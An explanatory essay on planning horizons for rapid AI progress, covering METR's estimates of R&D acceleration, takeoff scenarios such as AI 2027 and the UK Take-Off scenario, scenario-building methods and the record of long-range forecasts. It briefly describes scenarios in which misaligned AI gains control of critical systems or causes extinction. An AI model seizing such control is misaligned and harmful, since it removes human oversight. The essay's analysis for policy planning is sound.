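# How far ahead to plan for rapid AI progress

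## What is a takeoff scenario, and why is the uncertainty about it called deep?

A takeoff is the period in which AI progress accelerates from roughly human-level systems towards far more capable ones. A takeoff scenario describes a possible course of events through that period, which its author need not consider likely. Governments, AI companies and research groups use these scenarios to work out what to prepare, from computer security to laws and treaties. A scenario's stopping point is the date or event at which it ends, and a plan's planning horizon is the furthest point in the future that the planners explicitly consider. There is no settled answer about where to set these limits. Conditions could change so much within a few years of takeoff that a preparation suited to its beginning may be useless by its end.

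### The stages of takeoff

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI systems. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves people less time to check that the new model is safe. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some writers use the term for any use of AI in building AI, while others reserve it for a system that builds its successor with no human involvement. A takeoff could also happen without such a loop if companies bought computing power much faster than before.

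Authors usually put the stages in this order. First, AI automates coding, while people still decide what to build. AI then automates research, choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Next come systems at the level of top experts in most fields, and finally superintelligence. Authors choose this order because a computer can easily test software, AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first, and automated research then speeds up the later stages.

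People also dispute the order of the stages. If progress depends on slow experiments or scarce computing power, AI might match top mathematicians or lawyers before it could run a research programme. The stages may also overlap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allows for this in its safety policy, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examines. The company counts its threshold for automated research as met if either one model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress has doubled in pace and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Progress could double in pace well before any model could replace those staff.

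### Research automation in late 2026

AI companies say that the automation of coding is far along. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google on "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at his company. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave that figure in September, compared with less than 1 percent for February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the work goes.

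METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to the findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. According to Infobae's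 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The growth rates of the two add up, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Her estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. (The sum comes to 3 if algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, and to 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds.) Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, she works with 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing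 power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments stays fixed, labour must rise by the square of the gain, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that the labour increase needed at present is perhaps 10 times. If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, her "naive extrapolation" is that superintelligence arrives within a year.

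In informal polls, staff at Anthropic gave a similar number, about 12 times, but the match adds little support. METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey and to the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

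There are also reasons to doubt that AI automation explains so much. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous work is still the smaller part of what the models contribute. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) traced an acceleration on three of four metrics to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 only with data from models that Anthropic has not released, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement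 carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said the size of the effect was hard to determine.

Anthropic's official position still changed quickly. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told the US securities regulator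 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without people, but might soon be able to.

So those who say takeoff has begun can point to the code and the doubled pace, and those who deny it can point to the people still directing the research. Better measurement may not settle this disagreement soon, because the relevant model capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the rest of the title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

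### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date. For example, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on its own research to forecast that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. He considered nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year, when anyone will be able to check whether he was right.

A scenario describes a way the future could go, without claiming that it will. Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines scenarios as combinations of uncertain features of the world, each set to a particular value, often with a narrative added. It gives the example of three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. At most one of the three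 can come true. Korinek offers the five-year scenario as a case to prepare for, so a reader who thinks it unlikely has not refuted him.

A plan specifies who will do what, and when. Under its policy, Anthropic intends to respond at its threshold by recording critical AI-development activity, using AI to look for insider threats from humans or machines, and systematically testing whether its models behave as intended. The pace of progress is the signpost here, an observable sign that planners choose in advance to judge which future is arriving. The doubling is the trigger, the value at which a prepared action starts.

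Plans of this kind still rely on forecasts. Benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Its policy therefore lets the company act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This gives it more time for preparations that take long to complete. But the trigger now depends on the company's forecasts, and much of their basis is not public.

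### Deep uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes with known odds. A fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but it knows from decades of records what share will, so it can set a premium by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a summary of research at the policy institute RAND, calls uncertainty deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the best model linking actions to consequences or the likelihood of future events. Fuller definitions add disagreement about the value of the outcomes.

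One of their cases shows how much a conclusion can depend on a single unknown. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. The answer depended heavily on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured victims after a large attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent that uncertainty, so they assumed Congress would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts tested thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain quantities and found that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the conclusion.

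Takeoff fits each part of the definition. The right model is in doubt. If labour had a weight of 0.3 in Cotra's formula instead of 0.5, the same gain in algorithms would require researchers to work about 10 to 39 times faster, rather than the 4 to 9 times she calculated. Access to a laboratory's data does not settle such questions either. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

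The likelihoods are uncertain because forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, and Convergence Analysis points out that there have been no past transitions to advanced AI. Experts and trained forecasters who argued over AI risk for months still disagreed. It is even unclear whether an early takeoff would be good, since fast progress might be welcome if AI systems turn out to be easy to make safe but could be disastrous if they are hard to make safe.

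Planners can still plan under deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) assumes that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. It recommends both learning and robust strategies, which do acceptably well across many futures instead of best in one.

### One decision: verifying a treaty

RAND researcher Rachel Steratore thinks now is the time to prepare, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). It is less obvious what to prepare for. One decision, for example, is whether to fund treaty-verification technology today. This technology would let one government confirm that another is keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, perhaps by checking how data centres use their chips.

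In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then reach powerful AI first. A limit that each side could verify the other was keeping would answer that worry, but not his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

If the odds were known, simple arithmetic would settle whether to fund the programme. For example, if it costs 1 unit and is worth 50 in the futures where a treaty depends on it, it is worth funding when the chance of such a future exceeds 2 percent. Under deep uncertainty, people disagree about that chance, about whether the instruments would work, and about whether a treaty would be good.

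How far ahead planners look can determine whether they prepare to verify an AI treaty, before they do any calculation. Planners who stop at the automation of coding will think about company security and monitoring, and may see no treaty to verify. If they look as far as superintelligence, they may foresee governments wanting a treaty but having no means of checking it. That prospect depends on guesses that rival states will want limits, that training will still need large, visible data centres, and that AI will not by then have made verification or evasion easy. If the verification tools took three years to develop, a programme begun in December 2026 would deliver them two years after Todd's date for near-full automation, whereas under Korinek's 20-year scenario the programme could wait a decade.

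Planners could also focus only on the early period of the AI transition, before AI greatly multiplies humanity's capacity for strategic research, and leave later problems to better-equipped thinkers, including AI systems. This is known as punting. It has little downside for problems that only require thought. But verification equipment, for example, would also have to be built, tested and trusted by rival governments, and some of that work may have to start before those thinkers are available.

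## Where do published AI scenarios stop, and how do their authors keep them manageable?

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He had meant to continue it to AGI and beyond, but he wrote in the introduction to a later scenario (reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum) that he "chickened out and just published up till 2026".

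He wrote the later scenario, AI 2027 (April 2025), with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. It opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. In October 2027 the story splits over whether the leading company keeps using a misaligned model, and both branches continue through superintelligence. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the outcomes are human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

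Other authors write several scenarios instead of one. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, writes for policymakers who do not want to rely on a single scenario. CFG's *The future of AI* (July 2025) has five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in capabilities to a takeoff. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, also has five scenarios and updates a set that the office developed for British policymakers in 2023.

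In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the team calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

| Scenario | Published | Period covered | Stopping point | Branches | Reason given |
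|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2021 | 2022 to 2026 | End of 2026, before AGI | One | The author "chickened out" |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Mid-2025 to about 2030 | After superintelligence has decided the outcome | One story, two endings | To reach AGI and beyond, as the 2021 story had not |
| CFG | July 2025 | Mid-2025 to between 2029 and 2032 | Varies with the ending | Five scenarios, two endings each | No common date; about ten endings, so as not to overwhelm readers |
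| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 2026 to 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 | 2030 | Five | To stay relevant while individual models change |
| AI 2040: Plan A | July 2026 | 2026 to 2040, with an epilogue | Superintelligence in 2040 | One main story, several shorter alternatives | 2040 suits the narrative; space governance might put off policymakers |

Four of the five scenarios cover roughly four to seven years. Plan A covers 14, but only because the governments in it agree to slow AI down. Without that agreement, the scenario would have reached superintelligence in about four years.

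### Reasons for stopping

The Government Office for Science ends its main scenarios in 2030. It describes outcomes in that year because an account of particular models would soon be obsolete, and because it wants departments to share one baseline. However, a fixed date cuts off fast and slow scenarios at different stages. In the office's Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks only from 2029, so the narrative covers at most two years of its distinctive conditions. By then, misaligned AI systems already have significant control over critical systems. A department could use the scenario to test how it would cope with the arrival of such systems, but would learn much less about the years that follow. The office adds a few points on how each scenario might develop towards 2040, but warns that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over that period.

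An author can instead stop at a capability event, as the main story of Plan A does with superintelligence. This makes fast and slow scenarios easier to compare, since both show the whole approach to the same event. But the event still needs a date in the story, and readers may take that date more seriously than the authors do. In Plan A, people in 2040 hand AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and the intelligence explosion starts soon after. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some of the text of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this timing is "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AI systems of the time needed until 2100 to be sure they had solved the remaining problems, people should give them that time.

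*What 2026 Looks Like* ends where its author lost confidence, but *AI 2027* continues even though its authors lost confidence at a similar point. For 2025 and 2026, it relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In its 2027, AI speeds up AI research enough to bend those lines. The authors' median guess was that AI would go from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to surpassing all humans at all tasks within that year. They also thought it plausible that this would happen up to about five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years. A box at the end of 2026 explains why their uncertainty grew so much from there, which let them keep the later part for readers who wanted it. However, *AI 2027* covers 2027 in as much detail as 2026, so a reader who skips the box could easily take both years to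 be equally well founded.

Plan A's main text leaves out how humanity might divide up space. Alexander writes that the team worried policymakers in Washington would "get weirded out" by auctions for galaxies, so they moved this material to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The team could also have ended the scenario at the point where people hand the remaining problems to AI. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the authors told a reader that the AI systems might well be able to solve nearly all of these problems, but that the team wanted to sketch concretely what the solutions might look like.

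A wish to be concrete made Plan A longer, while concern for its audience kept the epilogue out of the main text. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes most of the future in Plan A as one its writer would be grateful for, around the 95th to 99th percentile of what they expect. It objects to the epilogue, where the distribution of wealth before AGI carries over into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. Someone who read only the main text would miss the part this critic most wants people to reject. Even with the epilogue kept separate, one commenter in a forum thread on *AI 2040* suspected that much of the piece was too "out there" to persuade politicians.

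Authors also run out of time. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on Plan A and hesitated to begin another scenario because "these megaprojects take so much time". It also wrote shorter alternatives, including Plan S, in which AI capabilities are frozen. In the comments on the group's announcement, one author said he had gone into less detail on these and let them trail off without a definite outcome. Asked why Plan S did not include increasing human intelligence, he said he thought this less important than others did and was reluctant to bring up such a touchy subject.

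Of these reasons, only lost confidence concerns how well the later years can be foreseen. A deadline or a nervous audience can end a scenario just before the part that matters most for a decision. Planners who use a published scenario therefore need to know why it ends where it does before they adopt its end date as their planning horizon.

### Why no set of scenarios can be complete

Suppose an author decides that ten features of the future matter, such as the speed of progress and the number of leading companies, and gives each of them five possible values. The number of combinations is

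5^10 = 9,765,625.

Reading about each combination for one minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. Each combination also describes only one moment, while a scenario unfolds over time. If every feature could take a new value each year, a scenario of T years would have 5^(10T) possible courses, or about 9 × 10^34 for five years. Most of these would be absurd, because companies and governments do not change at random from year to year, but each added year still multiplies the possibilities. Authors with limited time must therefore trade off the number of years they cover against the number of futures they describe. The AI Futures Project follows one story in great detail for 14 years, while the Government Office for Science describes five futures over four years.

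Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly through all the combinations of at most four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take. Its example is a study by Hua and Belfield of how well European competition law would work under different courses of AI development. Their parameters allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the law against one parameter at a time. This method misses effects that appear only when two parameters change together. For instance, someone who would rather get AGI in 20 years than in five might prefer five if AI is easy to make safe. A study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios.

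Even a long document will miss branches that seem obvious to someone else. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement praised the detail of Plan A but objected that the US government doesn't take over the AI companies in any of its many alternatives. The reader pointed out that the government has legal powers to do this and that voters might like it. Whether or not a takeover is likely, a company or foreign government that used Plan A as its only guide would be unprepared for one.

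### Choosing critical uncertainties

Authors usually begin by choosing a few critical uncertainties, factors that matter a great deal and whose course is hard to predict. The Government Office for Science uses six:

- how capable AI becomes
- who develops the leading systems and who can use them
- whether the systems are secure and stay under control
- how widely people adopt them
- how much human labour they displace
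- how far countries cooperate

Each has a scale from 1 to 5, with the ends marking the plausible extremes for 2030. The scale is relative to the present, so even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than in 2026.

Using several uncertainties helps distinguish futures that a government would treat as the same if it prepared only for different speeds of AI progress. For example, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and in both, AI progress slows after 2028. But in Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with AI-assisted attacks, and security scores 4. In Open Frontier, the gap between closed models and those whose weights anyone can download has narrowed, attackers generally outpace defenders, and security scores 2.

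CFG started with 25 factors that could change major decisions on policy, investment or research, according to the description of its method published with the scenarios. It then kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, dropping factors that mainly act through others, such as a global recession, and factors that are mainly consequences, such as job losses. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. For example, automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, even if no company uses them in this way.

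Twenty-five parameters with two values each would have given 33,554,432 combinations, while nine give 512. Choosing the parameters removed far more possibilities than all the later steps together, and it rested on the team's judgment, which differs between teams with different purposes. CFG dropped job losses as a parameter because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The Government Office for Science instead separated job displacement from adoption in its 2026 update, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs.

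One factor CFG dropped was a sudden takeoff, in which a leading developer goes from having automated half of its AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month. CFG reasoned that this would mostly make misaligned AI more likely. But the speed of takeoff also determines whether slow preparations, such as a treaty-verification system, can be ready in time, so planners who use CFG's nine parameters to prepare for takeoff would have to add it back.

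The grid determines which differences the authors examine systematically, but they can add other events while writing. In the ending called Hot War, for example, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains, although a Chinese move against Taiwan was not among the nine parameters.

### Removing combinations that do not fit together

Both CFG and the Government Office for Science then used morphological analysis, a method for problems with many related variables. Analysts list the possible values of each variable, check which pairs of values can occur together, and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

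This saves a great deal of work because there are far fewer pairs than combinations. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of these has 25 pairs of values, so the analysts need only 1,125 judgments to cover all 9,765,625 combinations. Each pair of values they rule out removes 390,625 combinations, so a single wrong judgment can eliminate hundreds of thousands of possible futures that nobody has looked at.

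For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Checking each outcome against every other reduced these to 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

CFG checked groups of two and three parameters, and gives four examples of what it discarded:

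- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, yet the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, and there is no international agreement.
- The United States and China are in an AI arms race, although AI cannot yet automate AI research.
- AI cannot automate AI research, and nobody knows how to align AI that is too capable for people to supervise.
- Powerful open-weight models are available, and there is no large-scale misuse.

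These four rules alone would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Only the first excludes something close to a contradiction, and it applies only without an agreement because an international consortium could be the leading developer. CFG excluded the second case as unrealistic because it expected governments to treat AI as a national security priority only once automated research brought very rapid gains. It excluded the third because less capable AI would make alignment less urgent. CFG says it left out the fourth "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay small.

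The second rule is open to doubt. In the Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, yet geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and cooperation scores only about 2 out of 5. CFG uses a different definition, counting only very large government projects that seek a decisive advantage, but it has still discarded something close to what the Government Office for Science considers worth preparing for. The fourth rule has a different drawback, because an official deciding whether to allow powerful open-weight models needs to see what happens if they do little harm as well as if criminals use them.

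The British scenarios similarly assume that adoption generally rises with capability, because more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. They acknowledge that AI could become very capable while high prices, legal barriers or cultural resistance keep adoption low, and that job losses might then be smaller. A finance ministry that wanted to estimate tax revenue in that case would have to write its own scenario.

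### Grouping the rest

Many of the remaining combinations differ in ways that hardly affect a decision, so the next step is to group them. CFG started with broad situations it considered essential to include, such as a tense rivalry in which AI research is automated, the United States has only a narrow lead over China and there is no treaty. It then asked whether changing another parameter, such as the availability of open-weight models, would alter the scenario's policy implications. If not, CFG merged that variation into another scenario. It aimed for about ten groups, the most it thought readers could use.

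Twenty experts, none directly affiliated with industry, then helped correct the result. The team had assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. It also added an ending to its takeoff scenario after Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models.

CFG saved work in two other ways, which helped it write ten stories in about eight months. Scenarios that begin the same way share their text until an event separates them. CFG also considered many numerical indicators but estimated only two for each year: the computing power used in the largest training run and a benchmark score for how well AI can do AI research. The published overview reduces the nine parameters to whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. This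 makes the set easy to remember, but a reader who uses only these two parameters loses the distinctions in the longer analysis.

Kilian and colleagues grouped their 15 million combinations differently. They asked experts what they expected for each parameter, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best matched clusters of the answers. This method relies less on the authors' sense of a good story. However, Convergence Analysis notes that such scenarios can be only as accurate as the experts' predictions, and experts disagree widely about AI.

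No matter how authors form the groups, the number of scenarios does not show how likely each one is. One of the five British scenarios is a takeoff, but that does not make the chance of a takeoff 20 percent. The experts had voted for variety and usefulness in the first set, and neither the Government Office for Science nor CFG gives any likelihoods. A planner comparing the cost of a preparation with its chance of being useful has to get the probabilities elsewhere.

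### Leaving out one's own response

The Government Office for Science also simplifies its scenarios by assuming that the UK government does not intervene. Including a response would have required separate versions for strict regulation, light regulation, public investment and so on. It would also have made the scenarios harder to use for testing policies, because a department that wants to know whether a retraining programme would help needs to see how many people lose their jobs without one. It can then add the programme to each of the five scenarios and compare the results.

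Other governments do act in these scenarios. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards, and in Take-Off, the United States controls access to the best systems. The simplification therefore suits the UK better than it would the American or Chinese government, whose decisions affect the course of AI development.

The assumption that government does nothing new also becomes less believable as time passes. It would be odd for a government to take no new action on mass unemployment or repeated cyberattacks for four years, and very hard to believe for 14. The office points out that better futures are possible with the right intervention. The later parts of each narrative are therefore best read as describing what a policy would have to prevent, not what officials should expect.

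Plan A limits its branches in the opposite way. Alexander explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while every other country has to behave believably, even when that means trying to thwart the United States. This too replaces many possible American policies with one. It lets the authors show in detail where their recommended policy might lead, but the main story doesn't show what would happen if the United States followed the plan badly or abandoned it halfway. The shorter alternatives cover some of these cases in less depth.

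### Nearcasting

Nearcasting begins with the present and changes as little as possible, whereas all the methods above begin with many possible futures and reduce them. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2022 for answering strategic questions about transformative AI, which would greatly speed up scientific and technological progress. A nearcaster assumes that key events, such as the arrival of this AI, happen in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, such as estimating who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting who will win it in several months.

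If a nearcaster had ten parameters with five values each and kept nine at their present values, only five of the 9,765,625 possible cases would remain. Karnofsky went further and worked through a single case in detail. He imagined a company called Magma whose leaders have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it with methods like those of 2022, rewarding behaviour that people approve of across many kinds of task, and nobody could say much about what goes on inside the model. Magma could delay a system by 6 to 24 months to make it safer without expecting a competitor to release a similar, less safe one in that time. AI would have many new commercial uses, but the world economy would not yet be growing by more than 30 percent a year.

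Because he had fixed so many assumptions, Karnofsky could ask precise questions about what Magma should do with the extra months, when it should deploy its system and what an international agency might contribute. Once he had answers, he could change one assumption at a time and see which answers still held.

Karnofsky started with this case instead of the most likely one because a nearcast is most useful if transformative AI comes soon. The world will have had little time to change, so the nearcast will be roughly right, and people will have had little time to prepare, so earlier thinking will be especially valuable. If transformative AI takes 30 years, the nearcast will be a poor guide, but there will be time to make better ones. Repeating the exercise periodically would also show how its conclusions change as the world does, which might teach planners about their own reasoning. He did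 not claim that this would be much of a test, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

The most important thing a nearcast leaves out is change on the way to the key event. Karnofsky recognised that a nearly unchanged world with transformative AI a year away implies a fast takeoff, and he thought reality was likely to be more gradual. In a gradual transition, a company might decide for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a model slightly more capable and more dangerous than the last, rather than face a single great decision. By then, AI might also have altered the economy, the law and public opinion, and so changed what a company or government can do. A nearcast also offers little information about AI built in a fundamentally new way.

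A nearcast's starting point also goes out of date. Karnofsky wrote his before the release of ChatGPT. A nearcaster in December 2026 would begin with a company whose AI already writes most of its code, and would want to reconsider how long such a company can wait. Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic, compared with Magma's 6 to 24 months, although this does not show how long Anthropic could have waited. Updating the starting point gets harder as the world changes faster, and CFG found that even one or two months of AI development could substantially change the paths it projected. At that pace, a nearcast could be out of date years before a slow preparation based on it, such as equipment for verifying a treaty, was ready.

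## How fast does foresight fail as a scenario gets longer?

People often say that experts can foresee almost nothing beyond about five years. The claim comes mostly from a project, lasting almost 20 years, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to predict political and economic events and then checked their predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Predictions were less accurate for more distant events, and specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields.

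But when Tetlock published these results in 2005, almost none of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy and found little to show either that long-range forecasting works or that it fails. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it's unclear whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, for which the two available sources disagreed. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check the forecasts. Muehlhauser also noticed that accuracy in Tetlock's data had fallen less by the fifth year than he had assumed.

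### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Some of Tetlock's participants also made forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared these forecasts with what happened. In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also judged how likely 40 possible border changes and secessions were.

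The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every case the same probability, the rate at which such events happened in the period. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

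| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: simple rule | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: simple rule | Borders: all forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with distance, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the longer period harder for everyone to forecast. Comparing the forecasters with the rule adjusts for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still only half the rule's at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and specialists did no better than other forecasters. If the trend continued, the border forecasts would be no better than a constant answer of 50 percent soon after 50 years.

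Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people understand the science of building a bomb better than the politics of moving a border. A weapons programme also takes years of physical work, some of which outsiders can see. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

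These results come from small groups who spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and the period turned out to be fairly quiet. In 1997, for example, the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5 percent on average, compared with 13 percent among the others. They scored better because no attack occurred by 2007, and would have scored worse if one had. A takeoff would be fast and unprecedented, so foresight about it probably fades sooner than foresight about nuclear proliferation did.

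### The record of AI forecasts

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is the best-known success among AI scenarios. In 2021 he anticipated the spread of chatbots, models that reason step by step, and the use of extra computing power while a model answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* joked that he "got it all right" before listing some misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive.

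Two of these predictions were off by well over a year, even though the events came within about 18 months of publication. A reader could have trusted the scenario's general direction, but a company that relied on its date for export controls would have been unprepared. The praise also came from Alexander, who was by then Kokotajlo's co-author on AI 2027. People remember this scenario because it did well, and nobody has counted the similar ones that failed.

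The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks AI 2027 more systematically, although this too is a self-assessment. It compares each measurable prediction for 2025 with events and estimates that overall progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, the project's estimate was closer to 75 percent.

The results varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly on schedule. But AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5 percent. AI also sped up research less than expected, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much it had been helping at the start. The leading company in the scenario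 was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

The 65 percent figure depends on averaging within categories first, which was done because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent.

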